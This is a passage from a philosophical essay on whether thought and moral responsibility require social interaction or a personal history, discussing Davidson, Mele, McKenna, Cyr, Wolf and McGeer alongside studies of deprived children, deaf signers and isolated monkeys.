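Montminy doubts that the first half of the argument works. He asks why an ambiguity about what a solitary Robinson means by "banana" should make thought impossible when other ambiguities don't, and finds no satisfactory answer. Claudine Verheggen, who accepts Davidson's conclusion, also sees a problem here. Two people looking at a table from different positions see different things, in one sense. If the common cause of their responses is unclear, the solitary creature is no worse off than they are.

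Verheggen therefore argues from the possibility of error. To have a language, she says, a speaker must know, at least inarticulately, that her use of words is subject to standards and that whether she meets them is an objective matter. A solitary creature can disagree today with what she said yesterday, but she alone decides which statement was right. Verheggen writes that such a creature has "the last and only say on everything, i.e. no say at all".

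That isn't quite true of a castaway. Suppose she decides that the red berries are edible, eats them, and is sick all night. The sickness wasn't up to her. Verheggen could reply that she can't tell from the sickness whether she made a mistake or was using "edible" in a new way. But a companion may not settle this either, because two castaways can agree that the berries are edible and both be sick. A companion does offer a second opinion, and disagreeing with someone is a very good way to learn that one might be wrong. Davidson and Verheggen are right if it is the only way. But if it is just the easiest way, thought depends on company only causally, and neither of them has ruled that out.

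### Crusoe and Swampman

Even if a mind needs others to start thinking, it may not need them to continue. Peter Hacker imagines a catastrophe that kills every English speaker except Crusoe. Crusoe's sentences would still make sense. Norman Malcolm, who held that a being who had always been alone couldn't have a language, could accept this, because Crusoe learned English from other people. Hacker answers that how Crusoe learned English matters only if the way someone got an ability helps determine what ability he now has, a principle Hacker finds dubious.

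Manninen thinks the principle is sound and compares persons with statues. A statue needs a sculptor and a culture to come into existence, but it remains a statue after the culture has disappeared. Similarly, a person needs a community to come into existence, but not to continue existing. Manninen is arguing against Lynne Baker, who held that a being must have interacted with other things, not necessarily people, before it can think of itself as itself. On her view, the island twin might meet this condition by interacting with gulls and shells. Manninen objects that thinking of oneself as oneself requires language, and that language requires other people. His view implies that at least two creatures must have become the first persons together.

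The comparison with a statue works for Crusoe, but it makes the island twin a hard case. Suppose the town twin is now alone on a second island, the only survivor of Hacker's catastrophe. The two women are identical molecule for molecule, and neither has anyone to talk to. Each tastes her soup and says, "Mother would have hated this." If Davidson and Manninen are right, the survivor has just had a thought about her mother, while her double has only made a noise. Davidson's Swampman, a replica created by lightning in a swamp, differs from the island twin mainly in having friends to return to.

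Many people reply that an exact duplicate plainly thinks. The island twin notices that the raft is sinking, works out which knot has slipped and ties it again. If the survivor did the same, whatever explained her behavior would seem to explain the twin's too. Farkas's view supports this reply, because the two women's situations are indistinguishable from the inside. Hacker's remark about abilities also supports it, since the twins can do the same things.

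A defender of Davidson can answer that a perfect forgery of a banknote can be spent as easily as a real one and still isn't money. The sunburn example makes the same point. The argument is convincing for the word "Mother", because the island twin has never had any contact with the town twin's mother, and it is hard to see what else could connect her thought to that woman. It is much less convincing for "soup", when she is holding the bowl. A reasonable compromise is that the island twin can think, but some of her thoughts aren't about the people she takes them to be about. This gives up Davidson's doubt that the replica has any thoughts, but keeps his point that it can't recognize people it has never met.

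Triangulation makes Davidson's view of the case harder to accept. Swampman has friends with whom it can acquire the history that Davidson thought it needed, but the island twin has only shells and gulls, which don't respond to things as she does. On this view, she could live alone for forty years, name every bird and plan every harvest without having a single thought before the sailor lands, then begin to have thoughts after some weeks of conversation with him. That is hard to believe, because she answered his first question sensibly.

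Someone who does believe it still has to say how the sailor should treat her that morning. She may still be in pain, and even if full moral status requires reasoning, company could give her whatever she lacks. Laitinen argues that a being with the potential for a person's capacities has a claim on others to do their share in developing them, and that the size of each share depends on their circumstances. By that argument, the sailor's share is large, because the sailor is the only other person on the beach.

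## Whether responsibility requires a history of upbringing

Suppose the island twin understands the sailor and throws a stone at his head because she thinks it would be funny. If the town twin did this, he would blame her, and most people would think he was right to. The island twin has the same sense of humor, scruples and control over her arm, but nobody brought her up, and she has hardly done anything before. Would he be right to blame her too?

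According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone responsible involves, roughly, thinking that she has certain powers and that her behavior came from using them. Normal adults may have these powers, while most people think very young children lack them. Internalists hold that an agent's present psychology settles whether she is responsible for what she does. Externalists, also called historicists, hold that how she came to have that psychology sometimes matters too.

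Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defines externalism more exactly. An agent's internal condition is everything true of her psychology at a given time, except how she came to be that way. Externalism says that an agent is sometimes responsible for an action when she would not have been responsible if she had done the same thing in the same internal condition but had come to be in it differently. The claim covers only direct responsibility, which doesn't come entirely from responsibility for something else. Internalists can therefore agree that a drunk driver's past matters, since he may be to blame for a crash only because he earlier decided to drink.

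Harry Frankfurt, the best-known internalist, thought that if someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, and acts on it, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt would therefore think the sailor could justifiably blame the island twin. An externalist might agree, since externalists claim only that *some* histories affect responsibility.

### Ann and Beth

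Alfred Mele's best-known case against internalism involves two philosophers who work for the same dean. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years, and she is confident that long days in the office would ruin her way of life. The dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann is so productive because of her peculiar hierarchy of values. He then has brainwashers install this hierarchy in Beth and wipe out every value that competes with it. In the version in Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

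Beth now matches Ann in every respect that internalists think relevant. If Ann deserves credit for reviewing a manuscript all evening, internalism implies that Beth does too. Many people think she doesn't, because the values that kept her at her desk aren't really hers. Mele also describes an exceptionally nice woman, who worked hard to become nice, waking up with the values of a ruthless killer and acting on them that morning.

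In a 2009 paper, Mele tests whether we excuse Beth only because we can blame the dean. He supposes that a brain tumor, instead of the dean, changed her values just as suddenly, and he expects that most readers who excused her in the original story will excuse her again. He also mentions a real man who became a pedophile because of a brain tumor and stopped being one after surgeons removed the tumor.

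Some internalists have the opposite intuition. Manuel Vargas considers a version of Beth who has evil values for just one day. He thinks she is responsible for the evil she does that day, because she has the control responsibility requires and acts with ill will. David Brink imagines a woman called Fig, whose psychosis makes her unable to respond properly to reasons. Manipulation restores this ability, and she then kills Professor Plum. Brink thinks she has no more excuse than a killer who had always had the ability.

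Brink's verdict is easier to accept than Vargas's, but it is a weaker objection to externalism. The manipulation restored an ability Fig had lost, whereas the dean's brainwashers destroyed values that Beth had spent years working out. Mele builds this difference into a principle under which an agent is not responsible for an action if four conditions hold.

1. For years before the manipulation, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
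2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, which he did not consent to and is not responsible for, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the action attractive.
4. He now either cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of implanted values that are radically unlike his old ones.

The nice woman who became a killer meets all four conditions, but the island twin meets none, since she had no earlier values for anyone to erase. The principle therefore gives the sailor no reason to excuse the twin.

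### Agents without a past

Mele's principle is a negative requirement, since it requires only that an agent *lack* a certain kind of past. A positive requirement would be that an agent have a past of some kind, which would excuse the island twin from the start. Mele is reluctant to accept a positive requirement because of instant agents like the twin. His first example was Athena, who appears by magic with beliefs, desires and values, and has a robust ability to shed any of her desires and values. He thinks that if Athena is possible, she is a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires a past. Someone who shares Davidson's doubts about Swampman will answer that Athena has no thoughts yet and so can't act.

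This answer does not apply to minutelings. In this thought experiment, technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years and exercise their muscles. They then give each body a complete copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories of that person's life. The minuteling wakes up and lives for at most a minute. Mele thinks it has real beliefs, because of the way it got them, even if Davidson is right about Athena. The minuteling must immediately make a serious moral decision, while the person whose psychology it received faces the same decision elsewhere. Mele has no view about whether the minuteling is responsible for what it decides.

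He suggests that many people find stories about instant agents hard to judge because the first action the agent might be responsible for is extreme adult behavior, such as a gruesome murder. The first action a child is responsible for is usually trivial, such as helping a playmate find his shoes. If the island twin's first act were to hand the sailor a shoe, giving her a little credit might seem natural.

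Michael McKenna imagines a god who creates Suzie Instant as a healthy adult of about thirty, with a full set of values and false memories of a normal life. Suzie Normal is exactly like her, except that she has lived that long and acquired her values along the way. Both now make the same decision for the same reasons, and neither can give up the values behind it in the time she has to decide. If Suzie Normal is responsible and nothing in her present psychology is missing from Suzie Instant, it's hard to see why Suzie Instant wouldn't be responsible too.

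McKenna used the pair to defend internalists such as Frankfurt. He argued that if a god can install all of a woman's values without making her less responsible, a dean should be able to install some of them without doing so either. An externalist can reply that Beth lost her earlier values, whereas Suzie Instant had none to lose when the god made her.

Suzie Instant also has many false beliefs about her past, which might excuse some of what she does. If the island twin throws her stone because she believes the sailor robbed her last year, she has made an innocent mistake, since nobody has ever robbed her. But this is an ordinary excuse, available to anyone with the same false beliefs, and it doesn't apply if she throws the stone for fun.

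McKenna is officially undecided about internalism, but he has also proposed a modest historical theory that distinguishes the two women. It applies to actions that come from values a person can't give up at the time. A person is responsible for such an action only if she has had an opportunity to assess those values critically, and to endorse and sustain them, free of interference that bypasses her ability to do so. Suzie Normal had years of such opportunities and Suzie Instant had none. It's less clear why an unused opportunity should matter. If Suzie Normal never thought about her values, the years in which she could have done so have left her no more thoughtful than Suzie Instant.

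John Fischer and Mark Ravizza connect responsibility more closely with upbringing. On their view, an agent has to take responsibility for the way she makes decisions. She must see that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for resentment, gratitude, indignation and the other responses P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes. She must also have based these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. An ordinary child gets such evidence by hitting her brother and seeing how he and their mother react. The island twin has the same beliefs, but her evidence consists of false memories.

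Mele tests the requirement about evidence by imagining a man called Phil. For philosophical reasons, Phil has long believed that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame, though he gives to charity and helps his neighbors. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief in his brain without drawing on anything in his past. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers will disagree. If it doesn't matter how Phil got this belief about himself, it probably doesn't matter how the island twin got hers.

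### The first action a child is responsible for

If responsibility required an earlier responsible choice of one's own character, no child could ever become responsible. Cyr uses this point to argue against externalism. The argument relies on constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is.

1. Agents whose whole character is a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do.
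2. There is no relevant difference between such agents and certain manipulated agents, such as Beth.
3. So manipulated agents such as Beth can be responsible for what they do.

Anyone who thinks people are ever responsible has to accept the first premise, at least for children who are just beginning to be responsible. An externalist therefore has to find a relevant difference between Beth and a child whose genes, parents and neighbors made her what she is.

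Mele answers by comparing two small boys. Mickey is a nice boy who has only recently come to see himself as someone others can fairly praise or blame. He does something kind for a playmate, and this may be the first action he is responsible for. Mike was a little rascal until manipulators gave him Mickey's values while he slept last night. This morning he does the same thing as Mickey. Mele is strongly inclined to think that Mickey deserves a little credit and Mike deserves none.

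McKenna objects to treating two such boys differently, because it is "just dumb luck" which values a small child starts with. Mele replies by reversing the case. Suppose the manipulators gave *Mickey* a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully did something unkind. Blaming him would seem unfair. Part of Mele's explanation is that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and changed his behavior. This gave him some control over his values, though not enough to make him responsible for them.

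Cyr answers that if neither boy was responsible for his values, it can't matter that one of them had a little control over his. Another reason to doubt that this control explains our reaction is that blaming Mickey after the manipulation would still seem unfair if he had been sweet from birth and had never learned anything from the consequences of his behavior. Mele also mentions that the new values are very different from the old ones, and that Mickey would probably not have been unkind without the manipulation. These facts explain the unfairness better, and they don't depend on how Mickey became kind.

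McKenna suggests that it doesn't matter how small children acquire their first values, but that the content of those values matters because some are so objectionable that they impair a child's ability to act morally. He limits this to beings who develop gradually, as humans do. Ishtiyaque Haji proposes a different mixture of internalism and externalism, on which an agent doesn't need a past to be responsible, but if she has one, it must be the right sort. His view explains why someone might excuse Beth and still blame the island twin. Mele counts it as externalist because it allows a bad past to excuse people.

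### Responsibility in degrees

Cyr thinks that an agent's history can make her less responsible, but can't by itself remove her responsibility entirely. He argues that people are more responsible when they have more control, and that luck reduces control. Beth's new values are a matter of luck, so she deserves some credit for reviewing the manuscript, but less than Ann. As she reflects on the new values and endorses or changes them, her responsibility gradually increases, much as a child's does.

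This explains some cases that are awkward for Mele. He tells a longer version of Beth's story in which, after a year, she has come to embrace her new values and is responsible for acting on them. Cyr asks why that couldn't happen immediately. In another case, Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months but gives in to his urges about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him another urge of ordinary strength, and he eats a snack. Mele agrees that Carl is responsible for eating it if he is responsible for his other lapses. But if the message were gradually made stronger, at what point would Carl stop being responsible? Cyr doesn't need to find a sharp boundary, because he can say that Carl's responsibility decreases as the message gets stronger.

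Even so, having no control over the origin of one's character is different from having little control over one's actions. Cyr points out that an expert archer has more control over where her arrow goes than he does. But an archer who got her skill from a pill yesterday would hit the target as reliably as one who had trained for twenty years. Similarly, Beth may be able to put the manuscript down as easily as Ann can. Cyr mentions an alternative view, on which the degree of responsibility depends on the quality of will an action shows. On that view, if the twins threw stones with equal malice, they would be equally to blame.

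| Position | Brainwashed Beth | The island twin |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism | As responsible as Ann | As responsible as the town twin |
| Mele's externalism | Not responsible | Undecided |
| McKenna's modest historical theory | Not responsible if she can't give up the implanted values | Not responsible if she acts on values she can't give up |
| Haji's hybrid | Not responsible | Can be responsible |
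| Cyr's view | Less responsible than Ann | Less responsible than the town twin |

### JoJo and Robert Harris

Terrible childhoods are far more common than brainwashing. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the favorite son of a sadistic dictator who lets the boy accompany him through his working day. JoJo grows up admiring his father and sharing his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and on reflection, he wants to be this sort of person. On Frankfurt's view he is responsible. Wolf thinks he isn't, because his upbringing left him unable to understand that what he does is wrong.

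JoJo's history matters to Wolf only because of what it did to him. Suppose he had a brother with the same childhood who learned that torture is wrong but tortured people anyway. The childhood alone would not excuse the brother. Now suppose lightning created an exact copy of JoJo. If JoJo's inability to understand excuses him, it excuses the copy too, although the copy never had a father. An internalist can therefore accept Wolf's verdict by requiring more of an agent's present psychology than Frankfurt did. Whether JoJo can't understand that torture is wrong, or merely doesn't want to, is a separate question.

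The philosopher Gary Watson discussed the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978, shooting them and then eating what was left of their hamburgers. Harris's father had beaten him and his mother had rejected him, and a sister remembered him begging for affection as a small child. Watson thought that this childhood doesn't simply excuse Harris but leaves us ambivalent. We are outraged at him while feeling sympathy for the boy he was, and we may suspect that we would have turned out just as badly in his place.

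Cyr compares this to how we soften towards a film villain when we learn about his past, which he explains by the villain's reduced control. Craig Agule offers a different explanation, which an internalist can accept. He thinks blame and sympathy may both be fitting responses to someone with a bad history, and that people feel conflicted because the two responses pull against each other. On this account, learning about Harris's childhood should change how we feel about him without lessening his responsibility.

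Imagining an exact copy of the adult Harris, formed yesterday, helps to separate these explanations. The copy would be just as callous but would never have been beaten as a child. If the callousness prevents Harris from responding to other people's suffering, the copy has the same excuse. Harris would have a greater claim to our sympathy, and perhaps to an apology from the adults who failed him, but it's much less clear that he would deserve less blame if both committed the same murders. This suggests that a bad upbringing excuses mainly through the damage it leaves.

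Beth seems to be an exception, because the brainwashing excuses her without damaging her ability to understand reasons. The difference may be that she already had values of her own, and somebody destroyed them. If Harris's sister was right, he was an affectionate boy whom other people made cruel. That makes him a little like Mickey, though Harris changed over years instead of overnight. An externalist could therefore say that Harris's history excuses him in its own right. But the slower the change, the weaker the comparison, because other people slowly shape part of everyone's character.

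### Scaffolding and moral ecology

Even if responsibility doesn't require a particular past, it might require continuing support from other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier philosophers such as Moritz Schlick held that the responsible person is the one whose future conduct can be influenced by punishment or reward. Critics objected that such views could sometimes justify punishing someone known to be innocent. More recent theories justify the practice of praise and blame as a whole, on the grounds that it tends to help people become and remain moral agents.

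McGeer (2018) begins *Scaffolding Agency* with a problem for the common view that responsible agents have a capacity to respond to moral reasons. If this capacity is like the fragility of a glass, then a person who fails to respond is like a fragile glass that happens not to break when dropped. Her failure is due to some chance factor, and it seems unfair to blame her for that. Saying that she was too lazy to think doesn't help, because we can ask whether she could have overcome her laziness and, if so, why she didn't.

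McGeer proposes that the capacity is a skill, like speaking a language. Skills come in degrees, take practice to acquire and decay without use. She thinks that responding to moral reasons is an essentially social skill, because people work out together how they should treat one another and keep revising the answer. So they need continual feedback from each other, which comes partly through reactive attitudes. If you resent something I did, I may apologize and notice such things better next time, and your forgiveness makes me more confident that I can. Or I may resent your resentment, and then we have to argue about which of us missed something.

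Others can hold an agent responsible before she has mastered this skill. McGeer requires only that she be susceptible to the influence of reactive attitudes and experience them as a form of moral address (roughly, as demands she ought to answer). The island twin meets this requirement if she blushes and puts down the next stone when the sailor shouts at her, even if nobody has shouted at her before. JoJo may meet it too, if years of protest from people he couldn't imprison would eventually get through to him. On McGeer's view, he could therefore be responsible even though he doesn't yet understand why torture is wrong.

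McGeer's claim that the skill needs continual feedback is more plausible for some moral reasons than for others. A castaway who comes home after forty years may misjudge which jokes are offensive or who should pay for dinner. But she doesn't need to hear about recent changes in the norms to know that she shouldn't throw stones at people, and she might keep that knowledge even if she stayed alone on the island for the rest of her life.

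McGeer also replaces the question of whether someone deserves blame for a past action with the question of whether they deserve feedback that could help them do better. She argues that not giving them this feedback would fail to respect them as a person. That is a good reason to argue with the island twin instead of silently rowing away. It does less to explain why most people would think that a man who confesses on his deathbed to a murder he committed fifty years ago deserves blame, even though he has no time to improve.

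*Building Better Beings* (Vargas 2013) also defends praise and blame as ways of cultivating moral agency. Vargas adds circumstantialism, the view that an agent's powers depend partly on her circumstances. Someone may be able to recognize and act on a moral consideration in one setting but not in another. A clerk might see that a payment is a bribe in an office where colleagues question odd invoices, but miss it in one where everybody takes such payments. Vargas calls the surroundings that support people's moral agency their "moral ecology". The island twin's moral ecology is very poor until the sailor arrives.

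Vargas holds one-day Beth responsible whatever her past, although he thinks an agent's present circumstances affect what she can do. His verdict conflicts with many people's intuitions, but this need not trouble him, because he approaches the dispute in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency* as a moderate revisionist. He thinks a good theory of responsibility will have to depart from common sense in principled ways.

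Ciurria (2015), in *Moral Responsibility Ain't Just in the Head*, goes further and rejects the view that an agent's responsibility depends solely or primarily on her intentional states, such as her beliefs and intentions. Using findings from social psychology and cognitive science, she argues that responsibility depends on history and environment much more than philosophers have appreciated. Her evidence includes research on whether people cooperate more when something suggests that they are being watched. Suppose a woman pays for her coffee on Monday, when a picture of eyes hangs above the honesty box, but not on Tuesday, when a picture of flowers hangs there instead. Her character alone wouldn't explain the difference.

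An internalist can accept all of this evidence and still deny that it refutes internalism. The eyes affect the woman by making her feel watched, and if she feels watched for some other reason, she should be just as likely to pay. Similarly, a bank clerk who hands over money to a robber with a gun has the same excuse if the gun is a convincing toy, so her excuse seems to depend more on what she believes about the gun than on whether it is real. Social support may also be like an orchestra that keeps a violinist in practice. She would get worse without it, but how well she can play tonight depends on her current skill.

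This reply is less convincing against Vargas. If circumstances partly determine what someone is able to do, then two people with the same psychology could differ in what they can fairly be held responsible for. The internalist can say that they have the same ability but that one of them lacks a fair opportunity to use it, as a swimmer keeps her ability when someone drains the pool. But then he has to concede that psychology alone doesn't settle responsibility, because an unfair lack of opportunity can also excuse someone. It doesn't excuse the island twin once the sailor is standing in front of her, because she can see him, knows the stone will hurt, and has every opportunity to put it down.

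## What studies of isolated and deprived development show

Suppose the sailor never comes, and a machine keeps the island baby fed and warm. Would she grow up kind, cruel or neither? Nobody may isolate a child to find out, so psychologists have studied children who had already gone without ordinary care, deaf people who grew up without a full language, and monkeys that scientists isolated.

These studies can test only for causal dependence. Even if deprived children turn out callous, it doesn't follow that good character partly *consists* in having had an upbringing.

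### Callousness after an institution

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2000 and 2001 with 136 abandoned children from six Romanian institutions, who were about 22 months old on average. The researchers randomly assigned half to foster families and half to care as usual, which generally meant a longer stay in an institution. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups probably came from the placement rather than from foster parents choosing the easier children.

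In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) assessed 95 of these children when they were nearly thirteen, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. They measured callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than those who had not. Among boys, the foster care group had significantly fewer than the care-as-usual group.

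The size of this benefit is uncertain. In *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) report that the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly when boys and girls were counted together. But children in the usual-care group were 7.20 times as likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. Few children in any group score that high, so the ratio could have changed a lot if two or three children had scored differently. The adults who rated the children also knew where the children lived. However, many children in the usual-care group had moved to families by the age of twelve, so the trial partly compared earlier moves with later ones and may understate the effect of a whole childhood in an institution.

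The project also produced evidence about which part of family life helped. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months and rated the caregivers' warmth and response to distress.

 

Among boys, the caregivers' response to distress helped to explain the benefit of foster care, but their warmth did not. So a boy may gain more from a foster mother who comes when he cries than from one who is cheerful. But the researchers randomly assigned only the placements, not how responsive the caregivers were. Boys who were easy to comfort may have received more comfort and also become less callous for some other reason. Picking up a crying boy also differs from telling him whether he has behaved well, although he may learn from it that people respond to distress.

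The groups still differed as young adults. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis by Megan Hare and colleagues of 93 of the original 136 participants, who were then nearly nineteen. In everyday skills such as communicating and looking after themselves, the foster-care group functioned like typical people aged 15.2 and the usual-care group like people aged 12.5. Both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution. These skills make it easier to live with others, but a person can have them and still cheat people.

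### Six months

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, most of them from institutions with poor hygiene, too little food and hardly any personal care. It compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain who had not been deprived. The children were not assigned at random, but the comparison is still useful because, as *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out, the Romanian children entered the institutions very early and virtually none left before the Romanian government fell in 1989. How long a child stayed therefore depended mostly on when she was born, not on how promising she seemed.

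In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed the adoptees to ages 22 to 25. Those who spent less than six months in an institution mostly resembled the British adoptees. Those who spent longer had more symptoms of autism, more trouble paying attention, and a tendency to be too friendly with strangers. These problems lasted into adulthood despite years in stable, caring families.

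| Outcome | British adoptees | Romanian adoptees, under six months | Romanian adoptees, over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed as young adults | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| Few educational qualifications | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Used mental health services at 15–23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |

Of the 72 people who stayed longer and whom the researchers could still assess as young adults, 15 had shown none of the measured problems at any age.

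The results for conduct, which covered dishonesty, fighting and defiance, bear most directly on character. At six, the children with the longest deprivation had no more of these problems than the British adoptees, but according to their parents, they had more by their twenties. Their estimated odds of having more conduct symptoms were about eight times those of the British group, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to thirty. When the young adults rated themselves, the groups didn't differ. Either the young adults overlooked their own faults or their parents had come to expect trouble.

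Callousness also often occurred without bad conduct. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, compared the fifth of the teenagers with the highest callous-unemotional scores with the rest. By their parents' ratings, 19 of the 22 high scorers with complete data had no conduct disorder, and by the teenagers' own ratings, 24 of 25 had none. If character is only a matter of conduct, a callous teenager who doesn't lie or fight may have a better character than his scores suggest. The researchers mention that a protective family may have kept these teenagers' callousness from affecting their behaviour.

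They also conclude that deprivation in institutions can produce callous traits, but their data give this only modest support. The high scorers had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the others (*p* = 0.08). The teenagers averaged 26 on their parents' ratings, above the cut-off of 21 that Pasalich and colleagues use for raised traits, but 20 on their own ratings, below the cut-off of 24. The Bucharest trial is better evidence that care affects callousness, because children were randomly assigned to receive it.

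Children who stayed longer in the institutions were also older when they left, so the harm may have come from deprivation at certain ages rather than from the total time spent there. Infections killed many children in the institutions, and those who survived a long stay may have been unusually hardy, in which case the study understates the harm.

At six, the children with the longest deprivation were much more likely than the others to have an IQ below 80, but by their twenties the difference had disappeared. They mattered just as much at six as they did later, so a low IQ score should not be taken as evidence of lower moral status. Similarly, if some of them became callous, we would have reason to worry about how they will treat other people, but we should not care less about what happens to them.

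### What deprivation takes away

The Romanian institutions deprived children of food, stimulation, conversation and affection all at once, so the damage might have little to do with missing social feedback. The Bucharest trial can't separate these causes either, because foster families supplied all of these things together. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) found that the foster-care group's IQ was about nine points higher at eighteen. Foster care also affected the body. At an average age of 22.6, participants assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those assigned to usual care (*Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*).

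Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys separated food from comfort. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes how he took infants from their mothers the day after birth and gave each one two artificial mothers. One was made of wire mesh and supplied food, while the other was covered in terry cloth and supplied none. The infants spent far more time with the cloth mother, which contradicted many researchers' assumption that food draws infants to a mother. The cloth mother never responded to anything an infant did, so the experiment tested the effect of comfort, not feedback.

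Harlow also kept infant monkeys in total isolation, which *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes as living alone in a cage where they could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. They had food, so hunger can't explain why they later behaved abnormally with others. But they also lacked touch, play and other monkeys to learn from, and any of these might have mattered more than the lack of responses to their behavior.

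Deprivation may also damage the ability to learn from later feedback. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* uses the Bucharest sample at about age twelve to link early deprivation, poorer learning of associations and later social problems. A boy who has trouble connecting his actions with their consequences will learn less from a scolding than his classmates do, even if his new family scolds him fairly.

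### Growing up without a shared language

Some deaf people grow up with food, affection and company but almost no language. Deaf children of hearing parents who don't sign often struggle to learn speech, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes how they also fall behind in understanding false beliefs. In a typical test, children hear a story about a boy who puts a toy under his bed and whose brother moves it while the boy is out. A child who understands false beliefs expects the boy to look under the bed. Deaf children's vocabulary and grammar predicted their scores even on tests designed to need very few words, which suggests that language helps them understand other minds, not just follow the question.

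In Nicaragua, deaf children began to create a sign language after special schools brought them together. The first pupils developed a simple version, which younger pupils learned and enriched. In a 2009 paper, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adult and adolescent signers over two years on a false-belief task that used little language. The adults who had learned the early version as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they did poorly on the task. Signers whose language developed over the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs.

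These adults had lived among other people for decades, so company alone had not been enough, but they could still learn. The sample was small, and the researchers did not randomly assign signers to learn new words, so some other change might have improved both their language and their understanding. But Gagne and Coppola (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, which studied deaf adults who communicate with gestures they invented at home. Without language, watching other people interact had not taught these adults to understand false beliefs.

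*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* discusses contrary evidence from a study of deaf young adults. The age at which they had learned to sign did not predict how well they understood other minds. However, the study included few people who had signed from birth, and its questions may have relied on written language, which would have disadvantaged good signers who read poorly.

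False beliefs matter morally because people often do harm by mistake. If a man takes your coat thinking it is his own, you have little reason to resent him. Someone who can't understand his mistake may treat him as a thief. Her judgment would be unfair, but that wouldn't make her unkind, and she might still give him her own coat if he were cold. Neither Pyers and Senghas nor Gagne and Coppola measured kindness.

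### Recovery among companions

Whether later companionship can repair the effects of early isolation depends on the animal and its companions. In 1972 Stephen Suomi and Harlow reported an attempt to rehabilitate four male rhesus monkeys after six months of isolation by housing them with younger females that had grown up normally. According to *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, after six months of this treatment the males socialized like normal monkeys and no longer made the repetitive movements typical of isolated animals. Melinda Novak and Harlow later had similar success with monkeys that had been isolated for a year.

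The experiment shows that six months of isolation need not destroy a rhesus monkey's capacity for social life, although it treated only four monkeys, and playing normally is not the same as being good. Young companions were enough to treat the males without a mother or any other adult, even though the companions could not have been trying to teach them anything.

Rodent studies conflict on whether companionship reverses the effects of early isolation. In *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats*, researchers isolated rats for four weeks from the age of about three weeks, which impaired their response to the high-pitched calls that rats make in friendly encounters. A week with other rats restored it. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, mice isolated for two weeks at about the same age still failed to distinguish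 distressed mice from others after at least two months with other mice. The studies used different tests, so the conflict may not reflect a difference between rats and mice. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a human child would recover, let alone a mind with a very different design.

The Romanian adoptees' IQs caught up, but many of their social difficulties persisted, so whether the effects of isolation are permanent has to be considered separately for each effect.

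### Inherited callousness and praise

Children given the same care still differ, and part of the difference is inherited. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites a review in which genes accounted for between 42% and 68% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits. These figures describe variation within the populations studied, so they don't show how much parents can influence any one child's callousness.

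Adoption helps to separate the effects of genes and upbringing, because the child inherits genes from one mother and is raised by another. If she resembles her birth mother, upbringing by that mother can't be the reason, although conditions in the womb might be. Shared genes also can't explain a link between how her adoptive mother treats her and how she behaves.

Luke Hyde and colleagues used this design in a 2016 study of 561 adopted children. *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion* reports that they observed the adoptive mothers with their children at 18 months and measured the children's callous-unemotional behavior up to 27 months. Children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behavior were at greater risk of callous-unemotional behavior. Praise and other positive reinforcement from the adoptive mother predicted a decrease in this behavior and weakened the inherited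 risk.

A second study of the same families found that fearless birth mothers tended to have fearless children, who were then more likely to behave callously at 27 months. Very positive parenting by the adoptive mother reduced this risk too.

This is some of the best evidence that feedback in particular affects character, because praise is a response to what a child does. As an invented example of praise weakening an inherited risk, suppose that in homes with little praise, children at inherited risk score 10 points higher for callousness than other children, but only 2 points higher in homes with a lot of praise. The inherited risk then has no single effect on callousness, because its effect is five times as large in homes with little praise as in homes with a lot.

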